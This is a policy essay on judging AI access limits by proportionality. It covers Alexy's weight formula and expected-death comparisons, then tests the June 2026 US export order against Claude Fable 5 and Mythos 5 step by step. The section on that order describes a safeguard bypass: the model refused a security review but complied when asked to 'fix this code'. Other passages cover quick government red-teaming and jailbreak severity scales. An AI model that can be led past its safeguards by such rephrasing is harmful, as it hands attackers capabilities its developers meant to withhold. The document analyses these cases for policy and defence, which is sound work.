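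Duarte also objects that the reliability factor can conceal a loss greater than the gain. Suppose a limit prevents a moderate harm that is certain (2 × 1) but causes a serious loss for which there is hardly any evidence (4 × ¼). *W* is ½, so the limit passes, although the loss is twice as severe as the harm. This could easily happen with access limits, because losses to patients are hard to trace. A developer that never measured its users' losses would do better under the formula than one that did.

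Duarte therefore proposes two separate tests. The gain from a limit must be at least as great as the loss, and the certainty of the facts behind the limit must also be at least as great as the loss. The three limits in the table would get the same results as before if a tie counts as a pass, but the limit with the hidden loss would fail the first test.

### What the formula leaves out

A three-point scale gives a thousand deaths and ten million deaths the same top score of 4. Alexy allows a finer scale of nine grades, each worth twice the one below, from 1 to 256. His example of its extremes is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. Ten million is 10,000 times a thousand, so even this scale is too short for the harms that people fear most from biology models. Alexy rejects a still finer scale because nobody could understand a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate".

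The formula also has no separate term for probability. *R* measures only how good the evidence is. If excellent evidence showed that a pandemic had a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring each year, *R* would be 1, and scoring its severity at 4 would treat it as certain. Users must lower the severity score to reflect the probability, and Alexy gives no rule for doing so.

Cases with more than two interests create another problem. Borowski explains that a later version of the formula adds up the weights on each side. A moderate loss to researchers counts as 2. If their lawyer describes it as a loss of both the freedom to work and the right to benefit from science, it could count as 4, even though the researchers have lost nothing more. A limit that had passed on reliable evidence would then only tie.

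The formula measures risk badly, which is consistent with Alexy's view that legal importance cannot be measured on a continuous scale and that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument. The formula is more useful as a checklist, because a developer who uses it must assess the evidence for the loss as well as for the harm. Courts can also balance without it. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* finds that his theory only partly describes the Constitutional Court's practice, and fits worst in cases where the Court strikes down a statute.

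### Comparing limits by expected deaths

Comparing expected values in a common unit, such as deaths per year, works better when the possible harms are very large and uncertain. In an invented example, a developer that excludes everyone from a model prevents an expected *H* deaths a year, estimated as described earlier, but causes 200 by delaying treatments and leaving hospital systems unrepaired. Vetted access prevents 90% as many deaths and causes 30 a year.

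| Policy | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Lives saved on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 0.9*H* | 30 | 0.9*H* − 30 |
| Full exclusion | *H* | 200 | *H* − 200 |

Vetted access is better than no limit if *H* is more than about 33. Exclusion is better than no limit if *H* is more than 200, so a developer that compared only those two policies would then choose exclusion. But exclusion prevents only 0.1*H* more deaths than vetting and causes 170 more, so it is better than vetting only if *H* is more than 1,700. For example, if *H* is 1,000, exclusion saves a net 800 lives and vetting saves a net 870.

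A developer should therefore judge each restriction by what it adds to the next milder one. If *H* is 100, as in the earlier pandemic example, vetting saves a net 60 lives, while exclusion loses 100 more lives than it saves.

If the developer is unsure of *H*, it can average its estimates, weighting each by how likely it is. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that *H* is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The average is 1,090, so vetting is best. If it raises the chance of the higher figure to 20%, the average becomes 2,080 and exclusion is best. The decision can depend on an estimate that the developer thinks is probably wrong. That is reasonable if some evidence supports the higher figure, because a 20% chance of 10,000 deaths a year is serious.

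A developer choosing between policies should use its best estimate of *H*, without reducing it further because the evidence is thin. If the developer has already allowed for thin evidence when estimating the probability, a further reduction would count the same doubt twice. An uncertain estimate can also be too low. Duarte makes a similar point about Alexy's formula, asking why doubt about the size of a loss should always make the loss count for less.

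Deaths are a convenient unit here because the example has deaths on both sides. Most access limits also deprive people of time, money and knowledge, which makes the comparison much more controversial.

### Whether the two sides have a common measure

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges weigh them arbitrarily or by habit. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

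The legal scholar Francisco Urbina has developed this objection at length. In one of his examples, which Mathews (2021) discusses in *Rights in the Balance*, a buyer must choose between a small, pretty house and a large, ugly one. She has a reason to choose each. But Urbina thinks size and beauty have no common measure, so comparing the houses can't give her a conclusive reason to prefer one.

Machín Mezher (2026), in *La racionalidad de la ponderación ante la objeción de «inconmensurabilidad»*, describes how Urbina applies the incommensurability objection to *Quila*, a British case. To deter forced marriages, the government had raised the minimum age for a spouse's immigration permit from 18 to 21, which also affected young couples who had married freely. Urbina asks how many forced marriages the rule would have to deter to make up for the burden on thousands of those couples. One could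 also ask how many attacks on hospitals a limit on AI access would have to prevent to make up for a year of research lost by thousands of biologists.

Some judges now agree with him. Lord Leggatt accepted the objection in his dissent in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a UK Supreme Court case about sanctions against Russia. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Long Shadow* criticises the court in another British case, *Jwanczuk*, which said that "there are no legal standards" for deciding where to strike the balance and deferred to Parliament. A reviewer who took the same view of a company's access limit would have no parliament to defer to, so the company would decide for itself.

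Alexy replies that judges compare how important each good is to the constitution, rather than comparing the goods directly. In one case he discusses, a satirical magazine called *Titanic* had described a paraplegic army officer as a "born Murderer" and later as a "cripple", and a lower court had ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered such an award a serious interference with free expression. It found the award disproportionate for the first insult, which it judged moderate at most because the magazine had given similar silly labels to several people. It found the award justified for the second insult, which it considered a serious humiliation.

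The case shows that people can rate very different injuries on the same rough scale and give reasons for their ratings. But Urbina has a good answer to the appeal to the constitution. The constitution protects both values, so a judge who consults it finds the same conflict. A company that imposes its own limit may not even have an agreed text to consult.

A more convincing reply is that people can compare things without a precise unit. Ríos Carrillo (2024), in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, gives the example of an observer who can't measure two clouds by eye but can see that one is as big as a house and the other as big as a car. Mathews similarly thinks a buyer reasons perfectly well if she chooses one house over another because it has twice as many bedrooms and is only slightly less attractive.

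A developer can work out what someone would have to believe to support an access limit. Suppose exclusion would prevent two more deaths a year than vetting, but 10,000 more biologists would each lose a year's work. Anyone who prefers exclusion must think that preventing one death is worth more than 5,000 years of research, much of which might itself save lives. Most people could reject that without knowing exactly how many years of research preventing a death is worth. Most would accept losing five years of research for each death prevented.

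Reasonable people won't be able to settle some cases between these extremes. Ríos Carrillo suggests that two options can be "on a par", or comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If so, a small improvement to one doesn't necessarily make it better than the other. Machín Mezher doubts that this is a separate category, and thinks such cases are usually near-ties that sharper criteria could resolve. On either view, the developer should admit that the figures did not determine its choice.

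### False precision

Legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argues in *Proportionality* that the proportionality test is a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". In *Total Freedom* he complains that courts now ask how intensive a restriction is, as if that could be measured, instead of asking what is right or wrong. Kai Möller, who defends the test, replies in *“Balancing as reasoning” and the problems of legally unaided adjudication* that striking a balance just means making a moral argument about how much of each value to protect.

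Möller is right that balancing doesn't have to be mechanical, but a calculation can still rest on an unstated moral judgment. The comparison of expected deaths, for instance, gives equal weight to a patient who dies waiting for a drug and someone killed in an attack. Equal weighting may be correct, but a developer that relies on it should state and defend it.

The legal scholar Thomas Riehm argued that Alexy's numerical scale is opaque and that his formula breaks basic mathematical rules. *Formale Überlegungen zu Thomas Riehms Kritik an der Gewichtsformel* (2014) checked the steps and could not confirm Riehm's findings. But the numbers can still be arbitrary even if the arithmetic is consistent. Another legal scholar, Niels Petersen, objected that the choice of scale may decide the result.

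Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, answers that Alexy uses numbers only to illustrate, and that a court needs to know only which side weighs more, not by how much. This works if the court compares only intensities, because serious outranks moderate on any scale. But it fails once the court multiplies intensity by reliability, because the outcome can then depend on the numbers chosen. For example, a moderate, certain loss and a serious, plausible harm tie if the intensity grades are worth 1, 2 and 4. With grades of 1, 2 and 3, *W* is 1.33 and the limit fails. With 1, 3 and 9, *W* is 0.67 and the limit passes.

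Alexy uses a doubling scale because he thinks rights should gain weight faster as the intrusion gets worse. That rules out a scale of 1, 2 and 3, but not 1, 3 and 9. If reasonable scales give different verdicts on a limit, a reviewer should treat the case as too close for the formula to decide.

Borowski defends the moderate view that balancing gives one right answer in some cases. He points out that people who discuss only hard cases overlook the easy ones. An easy case would be a filter that blocks homework questions about cells and prevents no attacks.

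### Rights as mere costs

Some critics object to weighing even when it is accurate. James Fleming, a constitutional scholar quoted in *Whatever Works* (2020), thinks that talk of balancing reduces people's basic liberties to "mere claims of interest". Urbina argues that rights concern who is entitled to what, and that adding up everyone's interests cannot settle that.

Suppose exclusion would prevent 210 deaths spread across the whole population and cause 200, all among people with one rare disease. On net, it would save ten lives. The patients could still object that they alone bear the added risk while everyone else gets the protection, and the net figure doesn't account for that objection.

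Ponomarenko (2023) notes that Alexy's formula sets no moral limits on the considerations it weighs. She cites Mattias Kumm and Alec Walen's view that human dignity can give a person a nearly absolute right not to be used as a means to other people's ends when the state would sacrifice that person's life or physical integrity.

The right not to be used as a means would seldom apply to an access limit. A developer that refuses to help a biologist doesn't use her for anything. Patients might die because she was excluded, but their deaths would be a terrible side effect, not the means of stopping an attack. The people an attacker might kill also have a right to life, so the developer can't decide which group to protect just by giving rights priority over public goals.

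The patients' complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Alexy's scale gives extra weight to severe losses, but it doesn't help here because both groups face death. The developer should look for an exception that spares the patients. It should not treat a margin of ten lives as enough to justify sacrificing them, especially since its estimates could easily be off by more than that.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

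Expected values can also lead to absurd results. Suppose somebody claims that an ordinary writing assistant has a 1-in-10-million chance each year of setting off events that kill all eight billion people. That amounts to 800 expected deaths a year, enough to justify withdrawing the assistant from everyone even if doing so led to 200 deaths. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion, the figure would be 0.8, and withdrawal would cause far more deaths than it could be expected to prevent. No evidence could distinguish between these two probabilities, so the decision would depend on an invented number. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to act on such calculations whatever the result.

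Alexy's reliability factor offers little protection against speculative claims of harm, because even at its lowest it only divides the harm by four, for example from 800 to 200. Duarte's version works better because it tests certainty separately, so a bigger imagined catastrophe can't make up for missing evidence.

Ignoring every small probability would also be a mistake. If each of 1,000 model releases added a 1-in-10-million annual chance of a pandemic, together they would add about a 1-in-10,000 annual chance. If the pandemic killed 10 million people, that would be 1,000 expected deaths a year, all of which would be missed if every developer ignored its own share of the risk. A cut-off for small risks should therefore apply to the combined risk from similar decisions.

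How someone arrived at a probability matters more than its size. The earlier pandemic estimate of 1 in 100,000 rested partly on invented inputs, but researchers could investigate and revise each one. The claim about the writing assistant has no parts that anyone could check. It would also fail Steel's consistency requirement, because someone could just as easily imagine that withdrawing the assistant would doom humanity.

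Developers can also check such claims against experience. If 1,000 separate warnings each gave a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe and all were accurate, about one catastrophe would occur every ten years. If decades passed without any, most of the warnings must have been exaggerated. A new capability has no long record, so this check is weaker and a developer would have to rely more on trials and simulated attacks.

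### Fixed thresholds and a protected minimum

A developer or regulator could avoid weighing each case by setting a fixed threshold in advance. Urbina prefers legal categories of this kind and accepts that his ideal resembles US constitutional law, where much depends on whether speech falls into a category such as "fighting words". Mathews replies that constitutions state rights so broadly that judges would have to invent the categories and add exceptions as new cases arose. Judges would therefore still use discretion when defining the categories and exceptions.

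Borowski adds that a rule fixed in advance can give the wrong result in a case nobody foresaw, and anyone who takes the rule seriously can't correct it. In the expected-deaths example, suppose a regulator allows a policy only if no more than 20 expected deaths a year remain. If *H* is 100, vetting leaves 10, so the regulator allows it. If *H* is 400, vetting leaves 40, so the developer must exclude everyone, which prevents those 40 deaths but causes 170 others. A threshold of 170 would have led to the right choice between vetting and exclusion, but the regulator could have found that number only by balancing first.

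Thresholds do have advantages. A company that sets a threshold before it tests a model will find it harder to talk itself into launching it afterwards, and a regulator can hold every developer to the same threshold.

A threshold may be most useful for deciding which dangers to weigh at all. Borowski mentions that treating reliability as all or nothing can make sense in some areas, such as criminal law. A developer could consider only anticipated harms, in the sense used earlier, and then weigh them against what users would lose. This would exclude the story about the writing assistant but keep well-supported estimates of rare disasters.

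A protected minimum guarantees some access regardless of how total prevented harm compares with total lost value. It might cover answers to ordinary health questions, help installing security patches, and the chance for anyone to apply for vetting. People in small groups would then keep some access even if their losses hardly affected the totals.

The guaranteed minimum can cause harm if it covers dangerous subjects. Suppose the developer that excludes everyone makes an exception for laboratories working on the rare disease, and this saves 150 of the 200 patients. If misuse through the exception kills five people a year, the exception is clearly worthwhile. If misuse kills 160, the exception causes ten more deaths than it prevents, though some people would still defend it as fair to the patients. Hardly anyone would defend it if misuse killed 10,000. An unconditional guarantee is therefore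 safest for subjects where misuse could add very little harm, such as the health questions and the security patches, while access to dangerous virology should still depend on vetting.

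## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, tested step by step

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The order is easier to defend for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, and its first few days are easier to justify than its full 18 days.

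### From Amazon's discovery to the return of Fable 5

In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

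The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Other officials say he asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing it. Both accounts of Amodei's response may be accurate, since asking for more time amounts to refusing if the deadline is that afternoon.

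At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence, "until further notice", for any "foreign person" to have access to either model, wherever that person was located (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick did not say why. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

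Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

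### What the bypass did

Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised the US government. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using both code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

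Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws. But Mythos 5 stood out for its ability to link several flaws into a complete attack without human help, and according to Moussouris, the technique didn't unlock that ability.

When Anthropic tested other models on the same code, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

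On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the technique allowed only the kind of code review defenders do every day (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Their opinion is good evidence about what defenders need and what other models can do, but weaker evidence about this bypass, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her.

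### The aim

National security is a legitimate aim, but it is too broad to help compare measures. The government's concerns suggest two narrower aims, which were to keep foreign adversaries from getting past Fable 5's safeguards and using its hacking abilities, and to control who had access to the Mythos models. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

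The bypass gave no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, because that model's vetted users already had abilities that Fable 5's safeguards held back. Only the order's second aim could therefore justify withdrawing it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentions a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass.

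The order would fail the first step if its real purpose was to punish Anthropic. The administration had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The administration's hostility is a reason for suspicion, but Amazon's warning explains the timing at least as well, so the order probably passes this step.

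### Suitability

If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking the reported technique prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could get the same results from Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public.

The government has defended its decision without publishing any findings. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarizes Politico's reporting, in which officials said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when members pressed him, S&P Global (2026) reports. But Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* says officials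 had told CAISI to stop similar work while they set up a new review process. The NSA may have done the evaluation instead.

An official also told Axios that the order left out other companies' models because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a sensible reason to worry about Mythos-level abilities, but to connect it to the bypass, the government needed evidence that the technique gave access to those abilities, not just to the bug-finding that other models could also do.

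*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, notes that before the launch AISI had needed only hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards in single exchanges, and days to extend the method to longer automated work. So officials could reasonably suspect that Fable 5 had weak points besides the one Amazon found. On the evidence of 12 June, that is enough for the withdrawal of Fable 5 to pass this lenient step.

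Later evidence makes the benefit look smaller. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a July test of four models' safeguards. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers could get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Attackers therefore had cheaper targets, although these may have been less useful for hacking. By then Fable 5 also had an extra classifier, so the test doesn't show how strong its safeguards were on 12 June.

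### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality, although the danger depends on what users intend and how well they protect their accounts. On paper, it cut off even a Canadian hospital's security team without stopping American criminals. The Harvard Law Review noted that the rule he cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order barred foreigners from every country.

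Suppose a model has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and 1,000 users are planning attacks, 800 of them foreign.

| Who is barred | Users shut out | Attackers stopped | Users shut out for each attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationals of a few hostile countries | 2 million | 500 | 4,000 |
| All foreign nationals | 50 million | 800 | 62,500 |
| Difference | 48 million | 300 | 160,000 |

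Extending the bar from a few countries to the whole world shuts out 160,000 people for each additional attacker it stops, and still leaves 200 American attackers with access. The real benefit would be smaller, because some foreign attackers would use stolen or borrowed accounts. Anthropic also says it already blocked access from inside China.

Nationality is also hard to check. Many people use a model through software their employer has built on it, and Greenberg Traurig warns that the controls could apply to this indirect use too. The developer would then need to know the nationalities of its own account holders and of its customers' employees.

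Lutnick may have wanted a complete shutdown all along. When Amodei told him that the nationality bar meant Anthropic couldn't keep the model available, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a reporter's post in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*. If he did want a shutdown, nationality was a legal route to withdrawing the models rather than a judgment about who was dangerous. A shutdown is more effective than a nationality bar because it also stops American attackers, but the government must then also justify cutting off every American user.

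### Necessity

For Mythos 5, the government could have asked Anthropic to cut off only the partners that officials distrusted. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that, some weeks earlier, Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. Unless officials had reason to distrust most of the partners, cutting off only the distrusted ones would have served the aim as well as shutting out all of them, so the Mythos 5 part of the order fails the necessity step.

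For Fable 5, the obvious alternative to a shutdown is the classifier that ended the dispute. Anthropic trained it to stop Amazon's technique, which it does in over 99% of cases, and to send those requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier is far less restrictive, but it didn't exist on 12 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that it leaves the model's abilities intact and does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. If the aim was to guard against unknown bypasses, the classifier was less effective than a shutdown.

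The government could also have set a realistic deadline. Officials offered Anthropic a chance to repair the model, but nobody can train and test a classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic might have managed it in three days, with an interim measure in place until then. For example, it could have sent all programming requests to Opus 4.8, probably within hours, because the fallback was already running. Programmers would have lost most of the benefit of Fable 5, but other users would have kept it. A strict test would still permit the shutdown, because a shutdown stops slightly more misuse than the interim measure. Under Bilchitz's approach, the interim measure counts as an alternative, so the order fails.

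Anthropic was partly responsible for the lack of an agreed alternative. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. If Amodei had offered an interim block that afternoon, officials would have found a shutdown much harder to defend.

The new classifier should be tested separately because it blocks more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, can find the same flaws. The classifier could still prevent harm if "fix this code" would have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find. It prevented almost no harm from the flaws in Amazon's report.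 By September, Anthropic was letting Fable 5.1's users search for flaws openly.

### What officials could know on 12 June

A fair test of the order uses the evidence officials had or could quickly have obtained. Several important claims emerged later or come from only one side.

| Claim | Who vouches for it | What officials had on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models find the same flaws | Anthropic, with general support from Moussouris and the open letter | Anthropic's assurance, without the full results |
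| The government assessed the risk itself | Kessler and unnamed officials | Possibly an NSA opinion, still unpublished |
| Officials spent hours asking for a voluntary withdrawal | Unnamed officials | Their own knowledge, though Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute ultimatum |
| CAISI considers both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | Nothing; Anthropic reported this on 30 June |
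| The new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Nothing; the classifier did not exist |

The case for acting was stronger from the officials' position at the time than it looks now. A company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic had reported a failure in Anthropic's safeguards, and other companies had called too. Nobody in government could be sure how much the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked a lot, attackers could copy exploits that no later fix would take away from them, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on at any time. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people depended on it yet. Anthropic said the bypass was minor, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. The shutdown took effect within hours and lasted less than three weeks.

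All of this supports a pause, but the order's short duration should count less in its favor than the rest. Lutnick had set no end date, although Sacks said the next day that he hoped for a quick repair. If we excuse officials for not knowing the results of Anthropic's later tests, we can't also credit them with knowing that the order would end in June.

### Balancing

Users lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and the best model they could still use, such as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In an invented example, this loss is $10 million a day across all users, and leaving the model up causes $200 million of extra damage a day if the bypass is broad. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of a broad bypass is above 5%.

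Suppose officials put that chance at 10% on 12 June, and three days of testing would lower it to 1%.

| Period | Expected damage avoided | Loss to users | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | $60 million | $30 million | +$30 million |
| Next 15 days | $30 million | $150 million | −$120 million |

On these figures, the government should shut the model off and then restore it after three days. A higher estimate of the damage would justify a longer shutdown, but whatever the exact numbers, uncertainty can justify a pause while someone investigates, and justifies it less as the results come in. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, and Moussouris had published her account by the 15th. To justify keeping the model off after about then, the government needed evidence that the bypass was dangerous, and it has never published any.

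The order also harmed defenders. The first US organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Some may have used the older Mythos Preview instead, which the order did not name. If 100 organisations would each have repaired two more serious flaws a week with Mythos 5 than without it, 400 flaws stayed open about two weeks longer than necessary. If attackers exploited 1% of those in the meantime, the order caused four attacks.

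Some harms outlasted the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, writes that customers learned from it not to rely on American models for anything essential, and that more US companies began talking about open models, the best of which are Chinese. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute, predicts that the order will strengthen other countries' efforts to build their own models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so if many attackers and defenders move to open models, the order will have undermined its own aim.

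The government might count Anthropic's three commitments as a benefit of the order, though Anthropic was already working with several agencies on testing before release. It is hard to justify using millions of people's access to bargain for more cooperation when officials could have asked for it directly.

A pause of a few days for Fable 5 was defensible, provided officials couldn't get an interim block. On the public evidence, the remaining two weeks were disproportionate, and so was the withdrawal of Mythos 5. Secret evidence of a broader bypass could change the conclusion about the two weeks.

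### A severity scale for bypasses

Much of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale ("jailbreak" is the usual word for a bypass). It runs from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to the initial level:

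- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level, for instance if nobody can repair the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets a 0.

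Amazon's technique would score high on discoverability, since anyone might type "fix this code". It would score lower on ease of weaponization because the researchers needed several manual steps. But if other models could do the same work, the capability gain was zero and the other scores wouldn't matter. Using the scale, both sides would therefore have focused on whether other models could do it, which they could test within days. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick essentially the same question on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. Until this was known, officials could have recorded a range of possible levels and ordered a short pause to narrow it.

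Anthropic illustrates the rule about capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same bypass scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is the right way to measure marginal risk, but it lets developers whose models share a dangerous weakness each score it at 0 by pointing to the others. The same problem arises when limits are judged one developer at a time. Anthropic was also hardly neutral in writing the scale, since its own evidence would have cleared it under that scale.

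CNAS proposed a similar scale while the models were still offline. Its scale also considers whether a bypass works only in a single exchange or throughout long automated tasks, which matters for models that can carry out whole attacks. CNAS wants the government to match its response to the severity, from fixing the specific bypass, to making broader changes to safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. If the levels weren't tied to responses, two officials could agree that a bypass is level 2 and still disagree about whether to shut the model down.

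In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It grades a bypass by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). Anthropic has also opened a channel where anyone can report a bypass of Fable 5 and later publish it. The channel pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, so it would exclude a bypass that unlocked help with biological weapons.

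## Burden of proof, notice, appeal and review

When the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about the Fable 5 bypass, neither published enough evidence to settle how dangerous it was. In such a dispute, the model stays available if the government must prove that the bypass is dangerous, but stays off if the developer must prove that it is harmless.

### Who must prove what

In human rights law, the authority that imposes a restriction usually has to justify it. In *Rainbow Mission Foundation and Others v. Hungary* (2026), which concerned bans on protests during the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that the need for a restriction "must be convincingly established". In the Playboy case, the US Supreme Court similarly required the government to prove that a plausible alternative would not work.

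The opposite rule would make the excluded person prove that the limit is unnecessary. A vaccine researcher blocked by a classifier could rarely do that, because she would need to know how many harmful requests the classifier catches and how a narrower one performed in testing. Usually only the developer knows this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company ran most of its evaluations in-house, although outside evaluators also tested some versions.

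Putting the burden of proof on users would also reward developers for not testing whether a narrower filter protects just as well. Such a test could give a user the evidence to win a dispute that the developer would otherwise win by default.

However, only the user knows some of the facts, such as what she is working on and which substitutes she has tried. *Review of Covid-19 measures by the European Court of Human Rights* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes a complaint by six Italian lawyers about having to show a Covid certificate to enter courts and detention centres. The European Court rejected it partly because they had not said whether they had any hearings to attend, or whether they could have taken part by video. A user who objects to a filter can reasonably be expected to say which requests it blocked and how that hindered her.

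Each side should prove the facts it has access to. The developer should show how dangerous the capability is and how well its safeguards work, and the user should show her purpose and what she loses by being denied access. The burden is harder to assign for less restrictive alternatives, because no developer can rule out every possible measure. The user could name a specific one, such as having her university vouch for her, and the developer would then have to show why it would protect less well or could not be put in place.

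This doesn't mean that a developer must prove a disaster is likely. Let *p* be the chance that a limit is justified, *K* the cost of keeping it if it isn't, and *L* the cost of lifting it if it is. Keeping the limit is the better choice if

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If lifting a justified limit would do nine times as much harm as keeping an unjustified one, the developer needs evidence only that the probability that the limit is justified is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it needs evidence that the probability is above 50%.

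### How much testing is enough

Evidence costs money, so somebody must decide when a developer has gathered enough. For the safety testing that EU law requires, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap, unintrusive tests, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails simple tasks is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so testing can stop. If the model passes or the results are unclear, the regulator can require more realistic and expensive tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

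They count a test as informative if it resembles real conditions, can detect changes in a model's ability, targets the risk in question and is scientifically rigorous. A test on which every model gets nearly full marks provides little information, even if it is cheap. The burden of testing should be judged relative to the developer's size, and a regulator can also consider how far the developer caused its own difficulties. For serious risks, they think the precautionary principle is a strong reason to keep testing until the estimate is reliable. They do not specify exactly how to weigh a test's informativeness against its burden.

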